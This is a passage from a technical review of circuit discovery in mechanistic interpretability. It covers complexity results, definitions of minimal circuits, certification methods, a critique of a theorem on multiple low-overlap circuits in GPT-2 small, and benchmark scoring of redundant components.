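Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that finding a smallest circuit is hard even in multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that consist only of layers like those in a transformer's MLP blocks. They treat a circuit as a set of neurons and test it by setting all the others to zero.

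The most basic problem is to find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the network's answer on one given input. This problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can find one quickly in every case. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem belongs to a class that is probably harder, because even checking a proposed circuit involves every input.

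The proof translates a known hard problem, finding $k$ people in a crowd who all know each other, into a circuit problem. According to Adolfi and colleagues, the circuit problem is already hard for a network with four layers, one input neuron and one output neuron, so shallow networks are no easier. It also stays hard when the search is limited to small circuits. GPT-2 small's graph of 32,491 edges, for example, has about 5.7 trillion sets of three edges and 46 quadrillion sets of four. The proofs make it unlikely that any method can always avoid such growth when searching over neurons in a perceptron, but they don't cover graphs like GPT-2 small's.

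Adolfi and colleagues show that no fast method can guarantee even a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one whose size is arbitrarily close to the smallest in proportion. These results do not rule out a fast method that guarantees a circuit at most, say, ten times the smallest size.

Two other results from Adolfi and colleagues concern whether a network has one circuit or many. Counting the circuits that work on an input is also intractable, and so is finding a small set of neurons that overlaps with every working circuit, which would be the natural way to prove that different circuits share a core. They also remark that redundancy makes a circuit easier to find, since a search is more likely to come across one of many, but harder to identify.

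These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be easier. But they mean that when a fast method returns a 68-edge circuit, the smallest circuit could have far fewer edges. Chen and colleagues searched all 2,048 subsets of 11 edges, and their three-edge circuit for IOI is the smallest of its kind among those subsets. It would be fairly easy to check whether two edges anywhere in GPT-2 small would do, because only 444 two-edge chains run from the embedding through one component to the output.

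### Four kinds of minimality

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimal circuit and illustrates them with a network that has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. Component $v_1$ outputs $x_2$; $v_2$ and $v_3$ each output $x_1$; $v_4$ and $v_5$ each output 1 if exactly one input is 1; and $v_6$ always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components output 1, so its output always equals $x_2$.

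| Kind | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of its parts breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$ |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit in the network is smaller | $\{v_1\}$ |

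Removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone from the locally minimal circuit makes it unfaithful, but removing both does not. Niels and Iván exploited the same weakness with their two constants that cancel. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 are faithful, five of these are subset-minimal, and only one is the smallest. A network can therefore have a unique smallest circuit and several subset-minimal ones. No two of $\{v_1\}$, $\{v_2, v_4\}$ and $\{v_3, v_5\}$ share a component.

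The smallest circuit also need not be unique, as the earlier tie between two interchangeable heads shows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses such a network to prove that considering only minimal circuits does not make the explanation unique. The circuit with both heads passes Wang and colleagues' original tests. However, it still works if either head is removed, so it isn't even quasi-minimal, and all four definitions favor circuits that leave out a backup.

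The weaker kinds are much easier to find. One way to find a quasi-minimal circuit is to add components in any order, starting with none, which fails the test, and ending with the whole network, which passes. At least one addition must turn a failure into a pass. Binary search finds such an addition in about 15 tests for 32,491 edges, although the circuit may still contain thousands of useless parts. Deleting edges in a single pass, as ACDC does, takes one test per edge. Repeating the pass until no more edges can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but takes up to a billion tests.

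Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but is unlikely to solve the harder problems because it runs too fast. The difficulty of those problems may also explain why Shi and colleagues found removable edges in published circuits, since even researchers working by hand couldn't test every combination of parts.

### What the guarantees cover

A single pass of deletions finds a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Under such a test, a part that the search could not remove early on can't become removable later. Ordinary faithfulness tests are not monotonic. In Niels and Iván's example, {A} is faithful but {A, +1} is not.

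Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test is monotonic, meaning that a circuit that passes will still pass when components are added to it. The test requires the circuit to match the model on every input in a region, while the components outside the circuit take any combination of values that inputs from a region at least as large could produce. Adding a component to the circuit only fixes that component at its real value, which the test already covered. A circuit that works only because the ablated parts happen to cancel would fail.

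With a monotonic test, researchers can also prove how small a circuit could be. A blocking set is a group of parts whose removal makes the rest of the network fail, so every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. In the example where A adds 2 and B and C add 1 each, {A, B} and {A, C} are blocking sets because removing either pair leaves only 1. The smallest set that contains a part from both is {A}, which is also the smallest circuit. If a search has found only some of the blocking sets, the same calculation still gives a lower limit on the circuit's size.

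Hadad and colleagues tried this on small image classifiers. To certify a circuit, they joined it to a copy of the full network and used verification software to bound the difference between their outputs over a small neighbourhood of each image. They compared this with the same deletion search using ordinary tests on sampled images:

| Images | Parts, ordinary search | Parts, certified search | Ordinary circuits that hold across the neighbourhood | Time, certified search |
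|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second on average. Certification added only one to three parts, so most of the ordinary circuits seem to have been slightly too small to be reliable. But each certificate covers small changes to a few images, not a whole task. Hadad and colleagues also acknowledge that verification is still too limited for the most advanced models.

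Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee that does extend to GPT-2 small, but it concerns the stability of the circuit and not its faithfulness. They run a discovery method on many random subsamples of the examples and keep a component only if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the resulting circuits. If each subsample drops an example with probability $p$, the decision about that component stays the same, with high confidence, under any

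$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions of examples. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p = 0.9$, that is four changes. On language tasks, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than EAP-IG's at equal or better accuracy, so much of what EAP-IG selects near its cut-off may be noise. A stable answer is not necessarily the only one, though. A method that always picks head A over an interchangeable head B would get a certificate for including A and another for leaving out B.

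### A proof that several circuits exist

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem. It guarantees that, under certain conditions, there are two circuits that share few edges and are both as accurate as the full model. The idea is that a large graph contains so many possible circuits that some must affect the output in nearly the same way.

They describe each edge by its contribution to the output. For a test with $N$ prompts and $m$ logits per prompt, this contribution is a vector of $D = Nm$ numbers. They assume that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' vectors. Suppose four edges have the contributions (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (1, 1). The first two and the last two both add up to (2, 2), so two circuits with no edge in common have the same effect.

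To show that such coincidences must occur, Chen and colleagues round each of the $D$ numbers to the nearest multiple of a tolerance $\delta$, which sorts the circuits into bins. If no edge contributes more than $B$ to any number, the circuits with $s$ edges fall into at most

$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

bins. A graph with $E$ edges has $\binom{E}{s}$ such circuits. If this is more than $K$, two circuits must share a bin, by the pigeonhole principle, and their effects differ by at most $\delta$ on every logit.

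The next step shows that similar logits give equal accuracy. Suppose the model's top answer leads by at least $\gamma$ on every prompt. If every logit changes by less than $\gamma/2$, the top answer stays the same. If the lead is 3, for example, the top logit could fall by 1.4 and its rival's could rise by 1.4, and the top answer would still lead by 0.2.

So far, the two circuits could differ by a single edge. To get a low overlap, Chen and colleagues count the circuits that overlap with a given one by more than a limit $\tau$:

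$$V_\tau = \sum_{t = t_\tau + 1}^{s} \binom{s}{t}\binom{E-s}{s-t}, \qquad t_\tau = \left\lfloor \frac{2\tau}{1+\tau}\, s \right\rfloor$$

Here $t$ is the number of shared edges and $t_\tau$ is the largest number that the limit allows. If a bin holds more than $1 + V_\tau$ circuits, they can't all overlap heavily with any one of them, so the bin contains a pair with low overlap. Some bin must be this full if

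$$\frac{\binom{E}{s}}{K} > 1 + V_\tau$$

### Gaps in the argument

Chen and colleagues assume in the formal statement of the theorem that there exist two sets of edges with little overlap and matching contributions. The counting argument is meant to show that they do exist, so the theorem is only as informative as that argument.

The most serious gap is that the pigeonhole step shows that two circuits are close to each other, not that either is close to the full model. Both circuits could favour John by 2 logits on a prompt where the model favours Mary by 3. Chen and colleagues state that both are also close to the model, but this doesn't follow from their sharing a bin. The counting argument shows only that some bin is crowded, and the crowded bins probably contain circuits that don't work, since random circuits usually recover almost none of a model's performance.

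One of their assumptions would close the gap, but it is too strong. It requires the logits of any pruned version of the model to stay within $\delta$ of the full model's, with $\delta$ below $\gamma/2$. Taken literally, this includes the circuit with no heads or MLP blocks. On IOI, that circuit receives only the final "to" at the answer position, so it has no information about the names. If the assumption held, every circuit would be perfectly accurate, and there would be no need to look for matching contributions.

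The formula for a circuit's output also contains a slip. It adds the contributions of the edges the circuit keeps to the full model's output, which already includes them, when it should subtract the contributions of the removed edges. The comparison between two circuits is the same either way, but the corrected formula shows that a circuit is close to the model only if the contributions of all the removed edges sum to almost zero on every prompt.

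The assumption that contributions add up is doubtful too. Chen and colleagues estimate each contribution from the slope of the output at the full model, but keeping a circuit of only 1,000 edges means removing 97% of the graph. Suppose two edges form a chain that supplies the model's entire logit difference of 3. Cutting either edge or both loses 3, but adding the separate effects would predict a loss of 6 for cutting both, and therefore a preference for the wrong name. Syed and colleagues found that slope-based estimates can be poor even for single edges. The proof also leaves out normalisation, which can help small circuits.

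### Putting numbers into the low-overlap condition

Chen and colleagues don't work out how demanding their condition is. The following estimate, which is not theirs, applies their formula to circuits of 1,000 edges among the 32,491 in GPT-2 small. It assumes that each output value has 32 distinguishable levels, or 5 bits, as for a logit with a range of 16 and a tolerance of 0.5.

There are about $2^{6436}$ circuits of this size. With an overlap of at most 5%, two circuits can share no more than 95 edges. About one in $2^{74}$ of all the circuits shares more than that with a given circuit, so the condition holds only if there are fewer than about $2^{74}$ bins. At 5 bits per value, that is enough for 14 values:

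| Largest overlap allowed | Most edges shared | Bins allowed | Output values covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | $2^{74}$ | 14 |
| 10% | 181 | $2^{290}$ | 57 |
| 20% | 333 | $2^{872}$ | 174 |
| No limit | 999 | $2^{6436}$ | 1,287 |

Fourteen values correspond to 14 prompts if the test uses only the logit difference, or to seven if it uses the logits of both names. Chen and colleagues define the output as the logits of the entire vocabulary, which gives about 50,000 values per prompt, so the argument fails on the first prompt even with no limit on overlap.

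Five bits is a favorable assumption. Chen and colleagues' own bin count allows for all 1,000 edges pushing a logit in the same direction. If each edge can contribute as much as the tolerance, that count requires 2,001 levels, or 11 bits, and the condition covers only six values. Their proof also counts one edge for each head and MLP block, which gives 156 edges for GPT-2 small instead of 32,491. With 156 edges and the 5% limit, the condition covers no values at 32 levels unless the circuit has only one or two components.

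Low-overlap pairs may still exist, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Chen and colleagues found one on IOI. The estimate also treats all the output values as independent, but most edges probably have similar effects on the outputs for prompts from the same template. If the outputs for 1,000 IOI prompts varied in only ten independent ways, the count would work again. But nobody has measured the number of independent ways, and without it the theorem can't explain the experimental results.

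### What remains of the theorem

The overlap count in the proof requires no assumption about contributions or margins. It applies to any collection of circuits, including all those that pass a given test. If more than about one in $2^{74}$ (roughly $2 \times 10^{22}$) of the 1,000-edge circuits in GPT-2 small pass, two of them must overlap by 5% or less. Working circuits could therefore be extremely rare and still include a pair that shares almost nothing. More than this fraction might well pass a loose test, such as choosing between two names on a few prompts, but sampling circuits at random couldn't confirm it because successes that rare would never turn up in practice.

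A network can have a huge number of working circuits without having several distinct ones. Suppose every working circuit needs the same 96 edges and the other 904 make no difference. There would be about $2^{5947}$ working circuits, but any two would share at least those 96 edges, overlap by more than 5%, and do the task in the same way.

Whether two circuits count as the same mechanism also depends on how finely a researcher describes them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, prove that without a fixed level of description, two interpretations are equivalent whenever they give the same outputs for the same inputs. By that standard, all faithful circuits are one mechanism by definition, whereas any two different circuits are different mechanisms if a researcher compares them edge by edge. A theorem about overlap can't determine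 which level of description between these extremes is right.

The margin step suggests that a confident model should allow more alternative circuits, because its answer survives larger changes to the logits. Yavuz found that separate groups of neurons that could each flip an answer were more common when the model was unsure. This is compatible with the margin step, because a large lead makes an answer easier to preserve and harder to flip.

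The counting argument also suggests that stricter tests should leave fewer circuits. Each additional independent output value with 32 levels divides the average number of circuits in a bin by 32. Starting from $2^{6436}$ circuits, about 1,287 such values would bring the average down to one. More prompts narrow the set only if they differ in ways that affect the circuits, so a thousand new names in the same template may narrow it less than a few prompts with a different structure. Comparing more of the output should also narrow the set, which fits the Edge Pruning results, where circuits overlapped more when they had to match the full distribution.

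## Whether scoring by performance and size assumes one mechanism, and what could replace it

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues argue that the usual scores assume a single mechanism, which matters if several circuits can pass the same test. Tests against a planted circuit, they say, assume that one correct explanation exists. Benchmarks such as MIB reward circuits that perform well with few components, which assumes that compressing a circuit further brings it closer to a unique, essential core.

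To show that the field holds this assumption, they quote how researchers describe their aims, but the quotations are mixed evidence. Wang and colleagues wrote of identifying "an induced subgraph" responsible for the task, which leaves room for others. Bhaskar and colleagues wrote of "the subset" most relevant to a behaviour, which does suggest only one. Either way, a researcher's choice between "an" and "the" is weak evidence of what a formula assumes.

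### What the formulas assume

The criticism that scoring assumes one mechanism is correct for planted circuits, because AUROC treats every edge outside the planted circuit as wrong. Suppose a model has 100 edges, of which 10 form the planted circuit and another 10 would do the task equally well. A method that ranks the planted edges first gets an AUROC of 1. A method that ranks the alternative edges first and the rest at random gets about 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from a random ranking, although its circuit works just as well.

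However, the people who build these models train them to make the answer key correct. Mueller and colleagues use AUROC only for their planted model, and they score ordinary language models with CPR and CMD, which do not use an answer key.

Those two scores depend only on how a method's circuits perform at each size. Two methods whose circuits perform equally well at every size get identical scores, even if the circuits share no edges. The calculation doesn't require compression to converge on a core or anything else.

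Chen and colleagues themselves rely on criteria that don't assume a unique circuit. Their case against a single IOI mechanism starts from two circuits that are about equally small and accurate, and they point out that existing criteria would rate both as good.

Many people do take the results to show that a model has only one circuit for a task, though. Mueller and colleagues describe their circuit track as testing how well methods locate "the most important subset of model components". Sun and Toneva cite earlier work as showing that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit for IOI, while the Pythia models use a different one. This comparison makes sense only if each model has one circuit for the task, or several so similar that any of them can represent the rest.

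### What happens to redundant parts

A benchmark that doesn't assume a single mechanism can still favour incomplete accounts of how a network does a task. Suppose a task has two stages, where head A₁ or A₂ can do the first and B₁ or B₂ the second. One method ranks the heads A₁, B₁, A₂, B₂ and has a working circuit after two heads. Another ranks them A₁, A₂, B₁, B₂ and needs three. The second method scores worse because it lists A₂ right after A₁, the head it backs up.

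MIB's penalty for including every backup is small. Suppose the backups make a method's circuits start working at 2% of the edges instead of 1%. On MIB's linear size axis, this adds at most 0.0075 to the CMD, which is the increase when the 1% circuit has a faithfulness of zero and the others are perfect. The average gap between EAP-IG-inputs and plain EAP is about the same size.

The larger problem is that once a circuit matches the model, the order of the remaining parts doesn't affect the score as long as the match holds. A method can put the backup heads third or last and get the same CMD. Yet Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining the full algorithm that a model implements. If that algorithm includes redundant parts, CMD doesn't show whether a method has found the full algorithm, as in the earlier example of two heads that can each do the task alone.

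The benchmark still has a good defence, because Mueller and colleagues designed its scores to compare across discovery methods "rather than across individual circuits". They also call their size measure a relative comparison. The number of circuits in the model hardly matters for that purpose. Even if GPT-2 had ten good circuits for IOI, a method that found one of them with 1% of the edges would be more useful than a method that needed 20%.

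Chen and colleagues consider the circuits meaningful and causally relevant, and don't ask anyone to discard circuit discovery either. They ask researchers to present each circuit as one valid realisation among many. This would change how researchers describe a circuit that scores well, but the scoring could stay the same. Rewarding methods for finding the redundant parts would require a different score.

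### Certifying that a circuit is stable

One response to changing circuits is to keep only the parts that don't change. Certified Circuits, the subsampling method of Anani and colleagues, keeps a component only if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the circuits it finds. It certifies a component as "out" if more than that share lack it, and otherwise abstains, which also leaves the component out of the certified circuit. A statistical correction for testing all the components at once keeps the chance of any wrong certificate below 0.1%.

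The results for GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the underlying method, show how much this removes. The table compares the circuits at their highest accuracy, on prompts like those used for discovery and on prompts with added distractions:

| Task | Test prompts | EAP-IG: edges, accuracy | Certified: edges, accuracy | Prompt changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | similar | 30.0%, 100% | 12.9%, 100% | 9 |
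| IOI | distracting | 80.0%, 99% | 48.7%, 100% | 8 |
| Harder IOI | similar | 20.0%, 100% | 12.5%, 100% | 42 |
| Harder IOI | distracting | 30.0%, 85% | 29.7%, 91% | 42 |
| Year completion | similar | 4.0%, 100% | 1.0%, 100% | 50 |
| Year completion | distracting | 4.0%, 100% | 0.8%, 100% | 59 |

The certified circuits are still large compared with published ones. The one for IOI has about 4,200 edges, or 12.9% of the graph. The comparison is also somewhat biased in favor of certification, because Anani and colleagues tried nine settings per task and reported the most accurate one, choosing the smaller circuit in a tie.

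The guarantee covers as many as 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts because the method deletes each prompt with a probability of 99%. A subsample then contains one prompt on average, so the vote is mostly between circuits found on single prompts, and no individual prompt can influence it much.

This method can fail when heads are redundant. Suppose the underlying method picks head A on 60% of subsamples and an interchangeable head B on the other 40%. With $\tau = 0.9$, the certified circuit includes neither head, so it can't do the task. The high accuracies in the table suggest that no essential components were lost this way on these tasks.

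Certification therefore restores a single answer for one discovery method and one kind of data, but it does so through a decision rule, which is no evidence that the model has only one circuit. The abstained components might be better evidence on that question than the certified circuit. Anani and colleagues regard them mainly as spurious, and some plainly were. In an image classifier, the neurons abstained on for the class "digital watch" mostly responded to things like hands and wrists. But a component can also be unstable because another one does the same job. Listing the abstained components, sorted by whether they substitute for each other, would come close to reporting a set of answers. Anani and colleagues also warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account.

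### Giving every edge a value

Much of the disagreement between circuits concerns edges near the cut-off. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, removes the cut-off. A graded circuit (Sun calls it a soft circuit) gives each edge $e$ the number

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big]$$

where $M$ is the model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with that edge ablated, and $L$ measures performance on a prompt $x$ with answer $y$. The number is the average change in performance when the edge goes. Every edge has one, so there is exactly one graded circuit for a given task, measure and ablation.

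Sun then asks whether a model uses similar circuits across variants of a task. Sun compares the circuits using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two graded circuits rank the edges in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A model is stable on a task if the average correlation between variants exceeds a chosen threshold for every division of the task on an agreed list.

The main experiment used addition in Gemma-2-2B, whose graph has more than 79,000 edges. Sun made 64 variants by letting each of the two numbers have one to eight digits, and computed a graded circuit for each. Linking variants with a correlation of at least 0.6 gave roughly five families:

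- both numbers have the same length
- their lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

At a threshold of 0.4, all the variants fell into one family, and as the threshold approached 1, each variant became its own family. The number of circuits therefore depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as one, much as the number of mechanisms depends on the level of description.

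The families corresponded to a difference in behaviour. The model was generally better at sums with the longer number first, and for some pairs of lengths, swapping the numbers changed accuracy by more than 20%. Sun infers that Gemma does not treat addition as commutative. The accuracy gap is good evidence that order affects how well the model adds, but it is less clear that the model uses a different procedure for each order, since a single procedure could also work less well when the second number is longer.

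The correlation is hard to interpret. It weights the ranks of all 79,000 edges equally, though most of them probably barely matter. Noise in the order of these unimportant edges could lower the correlation between two variants that share every important edge. Conversely, two variants belong to the same family if a chain of similar variants links them, so they may have little in common with each other.

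Graded circuits restore a unique answer by definition and avoid an arbitrary choice between interchangeable parts. But they don't find those parts, because two interchangeable heads each get a value of zero, the same as a head with no role in the task. They do let Sun ask a different question, whether a model handles related problems consistently. The answer is useful even without agreement on the circuit, since stability also helped predict how well models generalise in further case studies on Boolean expressions and sports questions.

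### Comparing interpretations through their implementations

Sun and Toneva accept that a circuit can have several interpretations and an interpretation can have several circuits. They conclude that comparing individual circuits or interpretations is ill-defined, so they compare whole families instead. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

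To allow for near misses, they measure how far apart two sets of implementations are:

$$d_H(P, Q) = \max\Big(\max_{p \in P} \min_{q \in Q} d(p,q),\; \max_{q \in Q} \min_{p \in P} d(p,q)\Big)$$

This is the Hausdorff distance for finite sets $P$ and $Q$. It is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other. If the implementations were points on a line, with $P = \{0, 1\}$ and $Q = \{0, 3\}$, the distance would be 2, because the point at 3 is 2 away from its nearest neighbour in $P$, the point at 1.

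Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by sampling. Starting from two models, they make variants of each by altering components outside its known circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a variant's internal activations resemble those of another variant of the same model more closely than those of a variant of the other model. Each of $n$ rounds makes this comparison once from each side. If $s$ counts how often the variant of the same model is closer, the score, called congruity, is

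$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the two models are indistinguishable, the same-model variant should be closer in half of the $2n$ comparisons, so $s = n$ and congruity is 1. If it is always closer, $s = 2n$ and congruity is 0. If it is closer in 150 of the 200 comparisons from 100 rounds, congruity is 0.5.

They calibrated the score on a task with known algorithms: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions, four that sort the list and two that count, and trained 100 different models to implement each. Congruity was high between models with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and only 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. The score could therefore distinguish small differences in algorithm from large ones.

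On IOI, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between them, which fits the earlier reports of different circuits. This is weaker evidence than the calibration because the two families also differ in training data and architecture, and either could make their activations less alike. Two Pythia models were also unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why. A task that both families are known to do in the same way would be a useful control.

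Their theorems suggest that comparing activations gives firmer evidence that two models' interpretations differ than that they are similar. If the activations differ by more than certain error terms, the interpretations must differ to some extent. Similar activations guarantee similar interpretations only if each interpretation is specific enough that all its implementations are close together. A vague interpretation, such as "the model finds the right name", has very different implementations, so the guarantee is weak.

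This approach tests whether two models work alike, rather than which circuit a model has. It still requires a circuit to determine which components the sampling can safely alter. If the published circuit omits a backup head, altering that head may change part of the mechanism. This problem would be worse if the method were applied to two low-overlap circuits in one model, because most of each circuit lies outside the other.

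### Disclosing assumptions and keeping an audit trail

Two position papers from 2026 would leave the scores alone and change what researchers have to report with them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, borrow a norm from econometrics, where authors state the assumptions under which their data support a causal claim. They ask interpretability researchers to do five things:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal
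- name the strategy that supports it
- list the assumptions it needs
- test at least one of them
- explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed

Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the performance measure reflects the property of interest. The first two concern redundancy, so an author who listed them would have to say whether the circuit is supposed to be the only route to the answer. Lin and Liu write that "Validation is not identification", meaning that a high faithfulness score would not settle that question.

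They audited ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. Six discussed the assumptions in part, and five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating what else the claim required. A larger audit of 30 papers adds little. Its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to show whether the main text had such a section. The coders also agreed only weakly about whether papers disclosed assumptions (kappa = 0.26).

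Lin and Liu also judge Wang and colleagues harshly in the smaller audit, recording no test in the IOI paper that could have counted against its claim. But Wang and colleagues defined completeness, searched for sets of heads that would show their circuit was incomplete, and reported finding some. This nearly meets the proposed norm, but they did not state how the failed test limits their claim. They could have written, "These heads can do most of the task, but the model has other parts that can do it too."

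*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what happens after publication. It starts from two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism. Guidelines would develop out of those discussions, and each claim would have a record of the evidence and assumptions it depends on.

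That record of dependencies could be useful for circuit benchmarks. When Gong and colleagues cast doubt on the list of backup heads in the hand-found IOI circuit, the record would have flagged every ranking that used that circuit as an answer key. Readers now have to work out for themselves which rankings may be affected.

Guidelines can also entrench the wrong standard. Lan and colleagues give the example of a minimality condition, which requires that removing any single component make the circuit match the model less well. When either of two heads is sufficient, a circuit containing both fails this condition and a circuit containing one passes, so an auditor who applied it strictly would reject the complete account. Lan and colleagues' caution that guidelines should stay open to revision and not serve as a definitive checklist would matter in this case.

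Disclosure makes authors say whether they are claiming a unique circuit or a set of circuits, and auditing makes that claim easier to correct. Neither proposal restores a unique circuit or produces a set of them. Unlike Mahale's criterion for filing circuit evidence with a regulator, neither requires the analyses to reach a set level of agreement.

### What a score for finding every part would need

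A score that rewards completeness has to test circuits after damage, because a redundant part makes no visible difference before it. MIB could supply a fixed list of removals in the same way that it supplies fixed counterfactual prompts. One possible score, adapted from Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, is the average gap between the model and the circuit over such a list $\mathcal{K}$:

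$$G(C) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|} \sum_{K \in \mathcal{K}} \big|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

In the two-head example, suppose the list has four cases, which are removing nothing, A alone, B alone, and both. The circuit {A} matches the model except when A alone is removed, where the model still scores 1 and the circuit scores 0, so $G = 0.25$. The circuit {A, B} matches in all four cases, so its $G$ is 0. A benchmark only needs to catch some omissions, and to catch them equally for every method. It doesn't have to establish completeness, which Mueller and colleagues rightly say nobody can do without knowing all the relevant parts. Keeping part of the list private would stop methods from being fitted to it.

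The removals should come from the whole model, not only from the submitted circuit, so that every method is tested on the same removals. They should also include combinations, because removing heads one at a time would miss a second backup that matters only when the main head and the first backup are both gone.

Size would need a different role, since the full model always gets $G = 0$. Counting every part, as MIB does, penalizes a circuit for including backups. A better penalty would count only idle parts, those whose removal never changes the circuit's score by more than noise under any removal on the list. In the example, B is not idle, because removing it changes the score once A is gone. A third head with no role in the task would be idle and count against the circuit. Two useless parts that cancel each other could still avoid the penalty, so some tests should remove groups of parts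 or remove parts only partially.

A circuit also scores better on $G$ if it includes parts that act only after an ablation. An account of ordinary runs can leave these parts out, but someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs them. Reporting the gap without removals and the gap with them separately would therefore be more useful for both purposes than one combined number. Neither number is enough to determine whether the parts form one mechanism or two. That requires running circuits on each other's prompts, edge by edge.

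Finally, the score would need testing on a model with known redundancy. The simplified IOI model in *InterpBench* has no backup heads. Researchers could add some by training two components to do the same step, so that the output changes only when both are replaced. The answer key would then contain both components, and a useful score should rank a method that finds both above a method that finds only one.
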